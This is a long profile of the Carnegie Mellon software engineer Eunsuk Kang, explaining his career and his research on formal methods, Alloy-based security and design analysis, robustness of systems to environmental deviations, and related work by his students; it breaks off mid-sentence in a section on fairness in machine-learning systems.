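# Eunsuk Kang: from formal methods at MIT to software engineering at Carnegie Mellon

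## Education, posts and present role

Eunsuk Kang is a software engineering researcher and an associate professor in the Software and Societal Systems Department of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The department used to be called the Institute for Software Research, and older papers and profiles use that name. Kang is mainly interested in finding safety and security flaws in software while it is still being designed. He writes mathematical models of the software and of the people, devices and networks around it, then uses a computer to search the models for flaws. Since about 2020 he and his co-authors have extended this work to systems with machine-learning components and, more recently, to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools, such as email or a database, to carry out a task.

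ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave its 2026 *Early Career Researcher Award* to Kang and to Sen Chen of Nankai University in China. The award normally goes to researchers within seven years of their last degree, though its committee can extend that window. SIGSOFT credited Kang with making software safer and more robust, including software that uses AI, and mentioned his work on formal methods, self-adaptation and design. Formal methods describe a system in mathematical logic and check its properties by proof or exhaustive search. Self-adaptation is the ability of a running program to change its behaviour when its surroundings change. David Garlan, a Carnegie Mellon colleague and co-author, nominated Kang. Chen received the award for separate work on the security of the software supply chain.

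### From Waterloo to Carnegie Mellon

Kang earned a Bachelor of Software Engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada, then a master's degree and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 2016 he spent ten days at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), whose page on his visit, *Dr Eunsuk KANG*, describes him as a research assistant in MIT's Software Design Group. Daniel Jackson, whose group at MIT produced the modelling language Alloy, supervised his doctoral thesis, *Multi-representational security modeling and analysis* (2016), on security flaws in software designs.

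Kang held two shorter posts between MIT and Carnegie Mellon, according to *Dr. Eunsuk Kang*, an entry in the ScholarLink directory. He was a postdoctoral researcher in ExCAPE, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on software synthesis, in which a computer constructs all or part of a program from a statement of what it should do. There he worked with Stéphane Lafortune, a control theorist, and Stavros Tripakis, who works on verification. He also spent a year at Toyota ITC, a research arm of the carmaker, working on connected vehicles, which exchange data with one another and with roadside equipment. The bibliography *Eunsuk Kang* lists the University of California, Berkeley, among his former affiliations.

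Kang was probably at Carnegie Mellon by late 2019, since *Eunsuk Kang*, his profile for the ASE 2019 software engineering conference that November, lists the university as his affiliation. He was still an assistant professor in 2022, when the NSF gave him a CAREER award, which Carnegie Mellon calls the foundation's most prestigious for young faculty. The grant of more than $500,000 was for developing theories and tools to help engineers design robust software. Its stated examples are medical devices and industrial control systems, whose critical operations should continue through faults and unexpected events. A year earlier, in a short single-author paper, *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, he had already argued that developers should write down how a system's surroundings might depart from expectations and design for those departures from the start.

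Kang was an associate professor by the time he received the SIGSOFT award. In *Kang Receives SIGSOFT Early Career Researcher Award*, Kohlhaas says Kang's work centres on how complex software behaves under uncertainty, a description that also fits the grant.

### Students, teaching and the robotics initiative

Kang's research group is called SoDA, for software design and analysis. Its students come from different places, and some have a second adviser in another field.

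Andy Hammer, who trained as an aerospace engineer at Iowa State University, began a doctorate with Kang in August 2023. An older CV of Hammer's names Fraser Brown as a second adviser and lists work on multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Hammer's later work concerns recovery. Proving that a system never enters an unsafe state is hard, as Hammer explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *Andy Hammer* (2025), so the analysis checks whether any sequence of steps leads from an unsafe state back to safety. This is a weaker guarantee than safety, and it may be good enough for a factory line but plainly isn't for a device that can kill a patient in the unsafe state. Hammer won an NSF graduate fellowship in June 2025.

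Yining She, whom Kang also advises, works on long-term fairness in ML-enabled systems, meaning software that includes at least one trained machine-learning model. She also uses language models to extract formal models from source code, which would remove some of the work that keeps many programmers away from formal methods. Parv Kapoor, advised by Kang and the roboticist Sebastian Scherer, studies robots whose controllers learn by trial and error. Changjian Zhang's doctoral project is about how far a software design can tolerate unexpected outside events. *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* (Zhang, 2024), the thesis proposal, lists Kang and Garlan as co-chairs of the committee.

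CMU SoDA's news about its members mentions two more people, Leo Liang and Simon Chu. Liang presented work on better ways to visualise formal methods at a 2025 workshop. Chu works on feature interactions, the problems that arise when separately developed parts of a system affect one another in unplanned ways. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues propose that the system relax some requirements while it runs, so that the conflicting features can coexist. Garlan and Kang are both co-authors, so the paper doesn't show which of them, if either, supervised Chu.

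Kang and Christian Kästner, a Carnegie Mellon colleague, developed a course on software engineering for AI-enabled systems. Researchr's record of Kang's conference work, *Eunsuk Kang*, lists their paper about the course, "Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems", under the 2020 International Conference on Software Engineering. They developed the course before ChatGPT's public release, when an "AI-enabled system" usually meant a conventional program that included a classifier or a recommender. In spring 2024 Kang added a course on designing large software systems, which he taught with Tobias Dürschmid.

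He is also part of the Robotics Security and Privacy Initiative at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute. Kang, Limin Jia, Christopher Timperley and Sarah Scheffler make the case for the initiative in Carnegie Mellon University's *Securing the Future of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. They argue that robots are spreading through industry faster than the means of securing them because developers put functionality first. They are particularly critical of robotics middleware, the software that connects a robot's sensors, motors and programs, such as the widely used Robot Operating System. AI components add to the difficulty because engineers have to ensure that they behave safely in a physical setting. They ask policymakers to require and reward security throughout development, fund basic research, encourage open standards and write clear safety and privacy rules. *Securing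 the Future* presents priorities more than research results, and it gives no figures to support its claim that insecure robots pose a far greater risk than past attacks on pipelines or medical records. It also takes a position on public policy, which Kang rarely does in his technical papers.

### What formal methods do

A formal model of a program is usually much simpler than the program. One common kind lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between states. A run of the system is then a sequence of events, called a trace. Zhang's proposal gives a small network protocol as an example. In a normal trace, the client sends a request, the server receives and acknowledges it, and the client gets the acknowledgement. In a faulty trace, the client sends the request and the network loses it.

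The engineer next writes down a property that the traces should have. A safety property rules out bad states, such as the client recording a request as delivered when the server has not received it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request gets an answer. A tool can then explore the states that the model can reach and look for a trace that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineer gets the trace, which shows step by step how the failure happens.

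Testing works differently, since a tester runs the real program on chosen cases. Zhang makes the usual complaint about this. Tests are good at exposing failures, but when they expose none the developer can't tell whether the program is sound or whether the next test would have broken it. Exhaustive search removes that doubt, for the model. It does so at a price, because the number of states can double with each on/off variable that the model contains:

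$$\text{number of states} \le 2^n.$$

Twenty such variables allow about a million states, and forty allow about a trillion. So engineers leave things out, or search only up to some size, and whatever they leave out goes unchecked.

### The world and the machine

A second limit matters more for Kang's work. A proof about software covers only what the software does, while the people who paid for it mostly care about what happens outside it. The British software engineer Michael Jackson, father of Kang's adviser Daniel Jackson, gave the standard account of this gap in the 1990s. In *tl;dr*, an essay on AI and software engineering, Kang and Shaw (2024) count his distinction between the world and the machine among the most fundamental ideas in the field.

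The machine is the software. The world is the part of reality in which somebody will use it, and the two meet only at a boundary of shared events: a sensor reading comes in, a command to a motor goes out. Three kinds of statement follow from this picture. A requirement, $R$, is a condition that should hold in the world. A specification, $S$, is a precise statement of what the software must do at the boundary. An environmental assumption, $E$, is a statement about the world that has to be true if the software is to meet its requirement. The developer's job is to establish that

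$$S, E \models R,$$

which means that in every situation where the specification and the assumptions both hold, the requirement holds too.

Kang's example is an infusion pump, a hospital device that delivers a drug at a set rate. The requirement is that the patient gets the drug safely. The software can't ensure this on its own because it has only the information someone typed in, so it depends on the assumption that the nurse enters the right prescription. If a tired nurse skips a step, the pump may follow its specification perfectly and still harm the patient.

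A plane crash shows the same structure with higher stakes. On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw on a wet runway and ran off the end, killing two people and injuring 56. An airliner slows down after landing partly by reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' push forwards. In the air reverse thrust can be disastrous, so software keeps it locked until the plane has landed. In the simplified version that software engineers usually tell, the argument for the design went as follows:

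- Requirement: reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.
- First assumption: the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning fast.
- Second assumption: the wheels are turning fast exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.
- Specification: the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when it receives the pulses.

The specification satisfies the requirement as long as pulses occur exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn exactly when the plane is on the runway. At Warsaw the second assumption failed. The wheels aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water without picking up speed, so the plane was moving on the runway but its wheels were not turning fast. No pulses came, and the software kept reverse thrust locked, as specified. A team could have proved beforehand that every line of the code met its specification, and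 the proof would still be valid.

Only half of the second assumption failed. Turning wheels still meant that the plane was on the ground, so the design still prevented reverse thrust in the air. But a plane could be on the ground without its wheels turning. This is awkward to fix, because relaxing the condition so that the brakes work on wet runways also makes it slightly easier for reverse thrust to engage in flight.

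The real aircraft was more complicated than the textbook version, and Kang and Shaw say only that the bad assumption was part of the cause. The A320 used two signs that it was on the ground, wheel speed and weight on both main landing gears. Either was enough to raise the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the plane, but reverse thrust depended on weight alone. Aquaplaning delayed the wheel speed signal, and so the spoilers. The plane also touched down on one side first, which delayed the weight signal, and so the reversers. The lesson still holds, because the software relied on both signals to infer a fact about the world that it could not observe directly, and both came late.

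Kang and Shaw cite a National Academies study on dependable software which found that bugs in the code cause only 3% of software accidents, and that poorly understood requirements and usability problems cause the rest. The study doesn't show how many accidents come from false assumptions, because it counts confusing screens together with misjudged runways. But it does suggest that checking code against a specification, the traditional focus of much work in formal methods, does not address most of the danger.

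Formal methods can still help. If the engineer models the environment along with the software, a tool can check whether the two together imply the requirement, and a failed check often reveals an assumption that nobody had written down. But the tool can't determine whether the assumption is true, so somebody has to ask the pilots or the nurses, and much of what they know has never been on paper. A trained model adds assumptions of its own, such as that the data it receives in use will continue to resemble its training data. Kang was still working with the distinction in 2026, when he co-wrote the workshop paper "The World, the Machine, and the LLM".

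In security, attackers deliberately look for an assumption that the designers forgot to protect, whereas a hazard such as a wet runway arises by chance. Many websites use a protocol called OAuth to let visitors log in through an account held elsewhere. Kang notes that many implementations of OAuth relied on the visitor's browser to share a secret token only with the parties meant to have it. An attacker can break that assumption with a malicious page that makes the browser send requests the visitor never intended.

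## Finding design flaws with Alloy

Attacks like the one on OAuth are hard to foresee because they depend on several parts of a system at once. At MIT, Kang looked for them with Alloy and its automatic checker, the Alloy Analyzer. He has continued to use Alloy, and in 2026 he and his co-authors used it to model an AI agent's tools.

### How Alloy checks a design

An Alloy model consists of sets, relations between their members, and constraints on those relations, with no step-by-step instructions. Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*, explains that an empty model allows everything and each constraint removes some possibilities, whereas an empty program does nothing and each new line of code makes more behaviour possible. A designer using Alloy can therefore leave a question open, and the analyser will check every way of settling it.

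Graph colouring, which Jackson (2012), in *three applications of model finding*, uses to introduce the idea, makes a good small example. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to colour the nodes so that no two joined nodes match. The model needs a set of nodes, a set of colours, a relation *adj* that pairs each node with its neighbours, and a relation *color* that gives each node one colour. The rule takes one line:

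$$\forall a, b:\ (a,b) \in adj \Rightarrow color(a) \neq color(b).$$

Suppose a designer believes that, under this rule, two nodes with a common neighbour always have the same colour. To check this, she first sets a bound, which Alloy calls a scope: say, at most two nodes and two colours. The analyser then turns each relation into a grid of true/false variables. One variable, $c_{ij}$, is true when node $i$ has colour $j$, and another, $a_{ik}$, is true when nodes $i$ and $k$ are neighbours. The colouring rule becomes a long list of small conditions, one for each pair of nodes and each colour:

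$$\neg(a_{ik} \wedge c_{ij} \wedge c_{kj}).$$

The analyser takes the designer's belief and adds its opposite, that some pair of nodes shares a neighbour but differs in colour. It passes the whole formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that make a formula true. Any solution is a counterexample, which the analyser converts back into a picture of nodes and colours.

With two nodes and two colours, the analyser finds no counterexample, because one would need two nodes and a common neighbour, which makes three nodes. If the designer raises the scope to three of each, the analyser finds a red node joined to a blue one and a green one, which shows that her belief was false. A search that finds no counterexample proves only that none exists up to the chosen size.

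Jackson defends the method with what he calls the small scope hypothesis, that most bugs have a small counterexample. He reports that in many case studies, a small scope would have been enough to find every bug the researchers discovered. This is encouraging but a little circular, since the studies could not count bugs that appear only beyond the largest scope anyone tried.

Small scopes still leave a huge number of cases. A design with only five relations, each between two sets of five elements, has about $10^{37}$ states. SAT solvers usually examine only a tiny part of that space, partly because one bad combination of values rules out every state that contains it.

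Researchers have used Alloy to find mistakes in designs that many experts had read. Chord is a protocol for finding data in a network of computers that has no central index, and the paper that introduced it is among the most cited in computer science. Chord's designers cited its simplicity as a reason to trust it. Pamela Zave of AT&T modelled Chord in Alloy, showed that it was incorrect and produced a version that works.

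### Misconfigured websites

Jackson's 2012 talk drew on work with three members of his group. Aleksandar Milicevic used Alloy's solver to run Java methods directly from a statement of their intended result. Joseph Near used Alloy to check web applications, and Kang used it to check security settings. One of Kang's examples was a tool for Facebook users. A user would ask whether only friends in the MIT network could see their private photos, and the tool might find that the user's mother could also see one of them.

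The fullest account of this work concerns Apache, a popular web server. Kang and Jackson's *A Model-Based Framework for Security Configuration Analysis* describes a lecturer, Alice, who keeps her students' grades in a password-protected folder on her course website. Mallory, a student, doesn't have the password, and his university account can't open her files. But the same server hosts his website, so he puts a script there and requests it through his browser. The server runs the script under its own account, which can read every file it serves, so Mallory can get the grades even though Alice set her password and file permissions correctly.

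Kang and Jackson built a tool that reads a site's real settings and files, adds them to an Alloy model of Apache and the file system, and searches for a way to reach protected material. They tried it on ten websites at MIT's computer science laboratory. At first it found Mallory's trick in all ten, because of a laboratory-wide setting that the site owners couldn't change. Kang and Jackson blocked that route and ran 24 checks, and nine of them failed, across five sites. One site exposed a list of user names and scrambled passwords. Kang and Jackson confirmed all nine flaws by replaying the requests behind them in a browser.

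### Poirot and attacks that cross layers

In the Apache study, Kang and Jackson already knew how the system worked. Kang's doctoral thesis deals with an earlier stage, when the designer has an outline but hasn't decided how to build it. A safe outline can become unsafe when the designer implements it on a platform such as the web. Designers tend to think about one layer of a system at a time, so they can miss attacks that use weaknesses in several. The thesis introduced Poirot, a tool that searches for such attacks across the layers.

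Kang, Milicevic and Jackson (2016), in *Multi-representational Security Analysis*, use an online shop to explain Poirot. Customers log in with a password and receive a token, a code that identifies them in later requests. To add an item to the cart, a customer sends the item's number and her token. The shop should never put an item in a customer's cart that she didn't choose, but Eve, an attacker, wants to make it do this to a customer named Alice.

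On the first run, the analysis finds two attacks: Eve might already know Alice's password, or the shop might give both women the same token. The designer adds an assumption that Eve doesn't know the password and a specification that every token is unique. The analysis then finds no more attacks, and the design looks safe.

Next she decides to run the shop on the web. Poirot's library has a ready-made model of HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate. The model includes the behaviour of cookies, but nothing about shops or carts. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser. The browser attaches them to every later request to that site, even if a page from another site triggered the request.

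Poirot joins the two models with a mapping, which is a set of pairs. If the pair $(a,b)$ is in the mapping, every event of type $a$ in one model is also an event of type $b$ in the other. "Add toffee to Alice's cart" and "request the shop's web address for adding toffee" become two labels for one event. The designer can leave part of the mapping blank. She might decide that the item number goes in the web address, but not yet where to put the token. Poirot then searches for a completed mapping and an attack at the same time:

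$$\exists\, m \subseteq S,\ \exists\, t \in beh(P \parallel_m Q):\ \neg Prop(t).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two models, $Prop$ is the security property, $S$ contains the pairs that her decisions so far allow, and $beh(P \parallel_m Q)$ is the set of traces that the models can produce when the mapping $m$ joins them. In words, the question is whether some way of finishing this design lets an attacker in.

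For the shop there is, if the token goes in a cookie:

1. Alice logs in, and her browser stores the token as a cookie.
2. She visits a page that Eve controls. It contains an image whose address is really the shop's address for adding toffee.
3. Her browser tries to load the image, so it sends a request to the shop with the cookie attached.
4. The shop receives a valid token and adds the toffee.

This attack is possible only when the shop and HTTP models are combined. The shop model alone doesn't allow it, because Alice never asks for toffee and Eve never has the token. The HTTP model alone shows nothing wrong, since browsers are supposed to load images and send cookies. Security specialists know the attack well as cross-site request forgery, but a designer who had never heard of it would still get the warning. She could respond by requiring each request to include an extra secret that Eve's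 page can't supply.

Poirot finds unsafe ways to complete a design but doesn't construct a safe one. Constructing one is harder because it requires finding a mapping that is safe for every possible trace, and ordinary Alloy can't do such a search. Kang and Jackson had helped build Alloy\*, an extension that can (Milicevic, Near and colleagues, 2015), but Kang, Milicevic and Jackson left using it to construct safe designs for later work.

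They tested Poirot on two public services. One of them, IFTTT, lets people connect other services with simple rules, such as "when someone tags me in a Facebook photo, post it to my blog". It uses OAuth to get access to the accounts. The most interesting attack starts when Alice visits a malicious page that quietly logs her in to the blogging service as Eve. Alice then creates her rule. Because she is already logged in, the blogging service asks only for her approval, and IFTTT links the rule to Eve's blog, so Alice's photos go to Eve. A forced login like this is usually a minor nuisance, but IFTTT's automation made it serious. The researchers confirmed the weakness on four services and told their developers, and three of the four fixed it.

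The other service, HandMe.In, sold coded stickers for lost property. Anyone who found a labelled item could enter the code on the website to contact its owner. An attacker could send a customer to the PayPal page for a sticker the attacker had already registered. The customer would pay for it and put it on her belongings, and if she lost them, the finder's message would go to the attacker. HandMe.In's developer fixed all the flaws the team reported.

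Poirot produced 15 counterexamples for the two services, and only four worked on the real sites. The other 11 came from errors in the models or from mappings that didn't match how the sites behaved. None of the Apache tool's nine were false alarms, probably because it read the actual settings, whereas Poirot's users had to guess at code they couldn't see. Kang and colleagues expect a site's own developers to get fewer false alarms, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

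### What the models cost and what they omit

Finding flaws this way takes much more human time than computer time. Each of Poirot's searches took less than 15 seconds, but the team spent about four person-months building Poirot's library of web models, which is only 1,200 lines long. Most of that effort went into collecting the facts and making the models accurate and general. Modelling and analysing IFTTT then took a week and a half, and HandMe.In took about two weeks. Kang had spent 12 weeks on the Apache models.

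If a model leaves out the detail that an attacker uses, the search will miss the attack, however large the scope. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened in their own case studies.

Reusable platform models are a partial answer. The shop's designer doesn't have to remember how cookies behave, because the library already describes it. In *threat modeling made interactive*, a talk from his time as a doctoral student, Kang promised developers that Poirot would spare them the "tedious task of enumerating a threat list". Whoever builds the library still has to do that work, which is worthwhile if enough people use the result. The team reused its OAuth model for IFTTT, and Jackson describes a similar library from Berkeley and Stanford. That library took 2,000 lines of Alloy, and each of five web security mechanisms then needed another 20 to 214 lines. The analysis confirmed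 two known vulnerabilities and found three new ones.

A library of known behaviour can reveal unknown attacks, because a new attack may be a new combination of familiar parts. The library won't help with a browser feature that nobody has modelled. Even with more modelling, Poirot would still miss some flaws because it checks one trace at a time. For example, it can't test whether an attacker could learn a secret by comparing how the system behaves with and without another user's activity.

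### A water treatment plant

Omissions can also make a system look less safe than it is, as happened in a study of a water treatment plant. The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs a small but complete plant for security research. *Model-Based Security Analysis of a Water Treatment System* (Kang, Adepu and colleagues, 2016) models the first three of its six stages in Alloy. The model of the water is crude, in that a tank has ten possible levels and the level rises one step when the inlet valve is open and the pump is off. The attacker can fake a sensor's readings or take over a valve or pump. The analyser searches for a way to make the tank overflow without setting off an alarm, using a limited number of compromised devices.

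Alloy found four attacks, taking about six seconds for each. In one, the attacker opens the inlet valve but tells the controller that the valve is closed and the water level is still low. A steady level is consistent with a closed valve, so no alarm sounds. When the team tried this on the real plant, the tank went from low to overflowing in about 35 minutes.

Three of the four attacks worked on the plant, and two of those were new to both the engineers who maintained it and the researchers who had been studying it. That is a good result for a model with ten water levels. The plant's manual already divided the levels into named ranges, which probably helped because the team didn't have to invent the simplification. The trials were laborious because an engineer had to stand at the plant and time each change.

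The fourth attack failed because an alarm went off. The model didn't yet include the monitor that detects unusual changes in the water level, and when the team added it, the attack disappeared from the results. This omission did little harm because a trial on the plant exposed it. If the model had instead left out something an attacker can do, the analyser would have reported no attack, and the team would have had nothing to test on the plant. The study deliberately assumes that attackers can't alter the controllers' code or physically tamper with the equipment.

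### AlloyMax and the best available solution

Any solution will do when the goal is to find an attack. In other design problems, the designer wants the best of many acceptable solutions, or has goals that can't all be met together. Ordinary Alloy treats every constraint as compulsory and returns solutions in a more or less arbitrary order. *AlloyMax* (2021), by Zhang, Wagner and colleagues including Kang and Garlan, added optional constraints and priorities. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference.

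In their example, a student is choosing courses. She has to take an introductory course that meets on Friday afternoons, among other times. She would like to keep Friday afternoons and Thursday mornings free, but she is also interested in machine learning, which meets on Thursday mornings. If all of these are compulsory, no timetable satisfies them all. If her wishes are optional and equally important, the solver happens to return a timetable that keeps Thursday morning free instead of including machine learning. To get machine learning, she has to give it a higher priority.

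AlloyMax turns priorities into weights and uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the compulsory conditions and then as much of the optional weight as possible. If $|C_j|$ is the number of optional conditions at priority $j$, each condition at priority $i$ gets the weight

$$W_i = 1 + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} W_j\,|C_j|, \qquad W_0 = 1.$$

Her two wishes about free time have priority 0 and weigh 1 each. Her interest in machine learning has priority 1, so it weighs $1 + 2 = 3$, more than both wishes combined. No number of lower-priority wishes can outweigh a higher-priority one, so the student can't say that she would give up the course for four free mornings but not for one. MaxSAT solvers can handle such trade-offs, but AlloyMax didn't let users state them.

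Zhang and colleagues compared AlloyMax with Alloy\*, which can express some of the same problems. With 60 courses and 70 students, Alloy\* took almost 27 minutes to find the best timetables. AlloyMax took 31 seconds, or less than one second when it used the model's structure to first treat each student's timetable separately. The comparison somewhat favors AlloyMax, because Alloy\* is a general tool that also solves problems AlloyMax can't.

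They also applied it to a network under attack. Shutting everything down would stop both the attacker and the service, so the operator wants to isolate the compromised parts and keep as many functions running as possible. In AlloyMax, keeping the functions running is a high-priority optional constraint, and keeping the existing connections is a lower-priority one. For a network of 26 components with two already compromised, the solver took 15 to 24 minutes, depending on the settings. That is slow for an attack in progress, though an operator could work out fallback plans in advance.

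## Robustness when the environment changes

Alloy can show whether a design fails under the assumptions in its model. In the talk *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, Kang (2023) asked what happens if those assumptions are wrong. One example was the iVotronic, an electronic voting machine. Voters are supposed to confirm their choice before they leave the booth, but some leave without doing so. A corrupt official can then step in, press "back" and change the vote. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) model this attack in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* and note that it happened in a US election.

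A designer cannot assume that every voter will always use the machine as expected. In much of his work at Carnegie Mellon, Kang tries to determine how far voters can depart from the expected behavior before the machine violates its requirement.

Ordinary verification doesn't provide the answer, because it checks a property $P$ of a machine $M$ in one fixed environment $E$. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, keep $M$ and $P$ fixed and let the environment vary. They define robustness as the largest set of deviations under which the property still holds. A deviation is a sequence of events that the machine allows but that isn't part of the environment's normal behaviour. The formula is

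$$\Delta(M,E,P) = \{\sigma \in beh(W) \mid \sigma \notin beh(E \upharpoonright \alpha_{EM})\}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a trace and $beh$ gives a model's traces. $W$, the "weakest assumption", covers everything the environment could do without causing the machine to break $P$. The last term is the normal environment, restricted to the events $\alpha_{EM}$ that it shares with the machine. Robustness is therefore the safe behaviour minus the expected behaviour.

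Their main example is a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, which killed several patients with overdoses in the 1980s. The machine can fire an electron beam, or X-rays at about 100 times the current. When it fires X-rays, a part called the spreader must be in the beam's path to weaken it. The property is that the machine fires with the spreader out of place only in electron mode.

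The operator normally presses X or E to choose the mode, Enter to confirm it and B to fire. For an electron treatment the sequence is E, Enter, B, and the original design handles this safely. But suppose she presses X by mistake, then Up to go back, and then E, Enter and B. The spreader moves out of the way, but the machine needs time to switch from X-rays to electrons. If she presses B before the switch is complete, the patient gets X-rays with no spreader.

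So the original design does not tolerate the sequence X, Up, E, Enter, B. In a redesign, the operator can fire only after the switch is complete, which makes the same sequence safe. Zhang and colleagues compared the designs by subtracting one set of tolerated deviations from the other. They found three kinds of operator error that only the redesign tolerates and none that only the original does. An ordinary check of the redesign might have found a new mistake without showing the designer whether she had fixed the old one.

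To find $W$, their tool works backwards from the states that break the property. It also removes any state from which the machine could reach one of those states through its own internal steps, because the operator could not then prevent the failure. $W$ may contain infinitely many traces, so the tool groups the deviations by the last normal state and the first unexpected event, and shows the shortest trace in each group.

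How robust a system appears depends on the property being checked. The team also compared two network protocols. The naive one, which assumes a perfect network, tolerated corrupted message labels, although the team had expected it to tolerate no faults. The property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, so wrong labels didn't violate it. The other protocol was designed for unreliable networks, and the tool found 107 groups of deviations that it tolerates. Eight of them matched none of the faults that the team had listed. In these, the sender gets an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent, which could happen if an attacker controls the network.

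This kind of robustness covers only safety properties, and it doesn't measure how likely each mistake is. A design that tolerates a hundred rare mistakes may be more dangerous than one that tolerates a single common mistake. The concept carries over easily to security. Kang (2020), in *Robustness Analysis for Secure Software Design*, defines a system's robustness by the attacker capabilities under which it still meets its security requirements.

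### Safe operating envelopes

Engineers in fields such as aviation call the range of conditions in which a system stays safe its "operating envelope". Meira-Góes and colleagues compute something similar for software. They represent a deviation as a set of extra transitions between states in the model of the environment. Their tool finds every set of extra transitions that the system can withstand and that can't be enlarged without making the system unsafe. There may be several such sets, because two transitions can each be safe alone but dangerous together.

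They used the tool to compare the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had no such record of accidents. Both pass an ordinary check, but in the tool's comparison the Therac-20 is strictly more robust. It had a hardware interlock that prevented it from firing X-rays until the protective part was in place, and the manufacturer left this out of the Therac-25 because it was expensive. In this model, the dangerous correction is from electrons to X-rays, because the Therac-25 lets the operator fire before the protective part has rotated into position.

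The team then changed the Therac-25's software so that it ignores the keyboard from the "beam ready" message until the part is in place. The tool found the corrected design exactly as robust as the Therac-20, with no extra hardware. However, the comparison covers only what the operator might do. A hardware interlock also protects patients if the software goes wrong in other ways, and the analysis does not account for this.

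The calculation can be hard even though the models are small, with at most 11 environment states. The basic algorithm ran out of time after five minutes on every case study. A version that skips redundant combinations finished each one in under five seconds.

### Controllers that learn

Engineers often train a robot's controller by trial and error in a simulator, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. The controller is usually a neural network, so nobody can list its states and search them as the Therac tools do. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe the mismatch with numbers. In one example, a car has to drive between two boundaries without going too fast. One number sets how strongly the car responds to steering commands, and another sets how strongly it responds to speed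 commands. The trained controller is safe at the usual settings, but at some others the car swerves across a boundary.

They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for quantities that change over time. The logic gives each run a score, $\rho$, that measures how far it was from breaking the requirement. If a quantity has to stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, the score is 2. A negative score means the run broke the requirement.

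The controller's tolerance is the largest set of settings at which no possible run has a negative score. Computing that set is out of reach, so the team looks for the smallest change that causes a failure:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta - \delta_0\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_{\sigma}\ \rho(\varphi, \sigma) < 0.$$

Here $\delta_0$ stands for the usual settings, $\delta$ for the changed ones, $\varphi$ for the requirement and $\sigma$ for a run at the changed settings. An outer search proposes settings, and an inner search looks for the worst run at those settings. In the improved version, the outer search also favors settings whose worst run differs from the worst run at the usual settings. For the car, two changes of nearly equal size scored almost the same, 0.130 and 0.125. But their worst runs had similarities of 0.900 and 0.995 to the worst run at the usual settings, so the first change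 was more promising.

An existing tool and the improved search were each limited to 10,000 simulations per run. For the car, the existing tool's closest failure was at a normalised distance of 0.191 from the usual settings, while the improved search found one at 0.156. For a simulated lunar lander, the existing tool found no failures, and the improved search found one at 0.020. The existing tool did better on one of the six systems.

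An engineer can use such a failure to retrain the controller or to build a monitor that warns when conditions become dangerous. As with testing, a search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that none exists. Zhang and colleagues also assume that small changes are more likely than large ones. This is reasonable for a single setting but less so across several, because a large change in one may be more common than a small change in another.

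### Relaxing requirements while the system runs

Even a carefully designed system sometimes can't meet all its requirements. Chu and colleagues give the example of a drone carrying a donor organ to a hospital. Turbulence drains the battery, so the safe-landing feature commands a landing while the delivery feature commands the drone to fly on. The usual solution is a fixed list of priorities, but the patient may lose the organ if landing comes first, and the drone may crash if delivery does. Chu and colleagues propose that conflicting features relax their requirements instead. The drone could lower the battery level that triggers a landing from 10% to 5%, or only to 8% if it also slows down to save power.

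The system uses the score $\rho$ to measure how much it has relaxed a requirement. Suppose a drone must stay above 5 metres for two seconds, and its height is 6 metres at the start, 3 after one second and 5.5 after two. Its score is −2. If the requirement applied only at the start, the score would be 1, so the system measures this relaxation as 3. A solver uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to find the actions and relaxed requirements with the smallest total relaxation, within limits that the user sets.

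Chu and colleagues ran two simulated case studies with 25 random scenarios each. In both, their method satisfied the conflicting requirements better on average than fixed priorities did. They had also expected it to give a stronger guarantee that each feature would meet its minimum requirement, but the results contradicted this. In the second study, a drone had to avoid both the edge of the map and another drone chasing it, and it sometimes ended up where no permitted relaxation of the requirements could save it. They conclude that fixed priorities may be better for a critical function such as emergency braking. This seems right, because better average performance doesn't make up for a braking failure.

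Chu, Garlan and Kang, with Justin Koe, later used the same mechanism for environments that get worse and then improve. Their paper, *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024), describes an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, it normally has five seconds to find it again. In murky water the system can extend this limit to as much as 15 seconds, and it tightens the limit again when the water clears. This approach replaces the separate rules that engineers usually write for falling back and for recovering. Across 100 randomly generated simulations, it satisfied the requirements better than TOMASys, an existing framework for self-adaptation.

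To save computing time, the vehicle re-evaluates its requirements only when it detects an event from a prepared list, such as a thruster failure. The designers still have to foresee which events matter.

### Fairness over time

The environment can also change because of the system's own decisions. In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) study how such changes can make an ML-enabled system unfair even if it was fair at launch.

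Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, and one group of applicants, $a$, has higher credit scores on average than another, $b$. The bank approves extra applications from $b$ so that both groups have similar approval rates. This standard of fairness is called demographic parity:

$$\big|P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a] - P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b]\big| < \epsilon,$$

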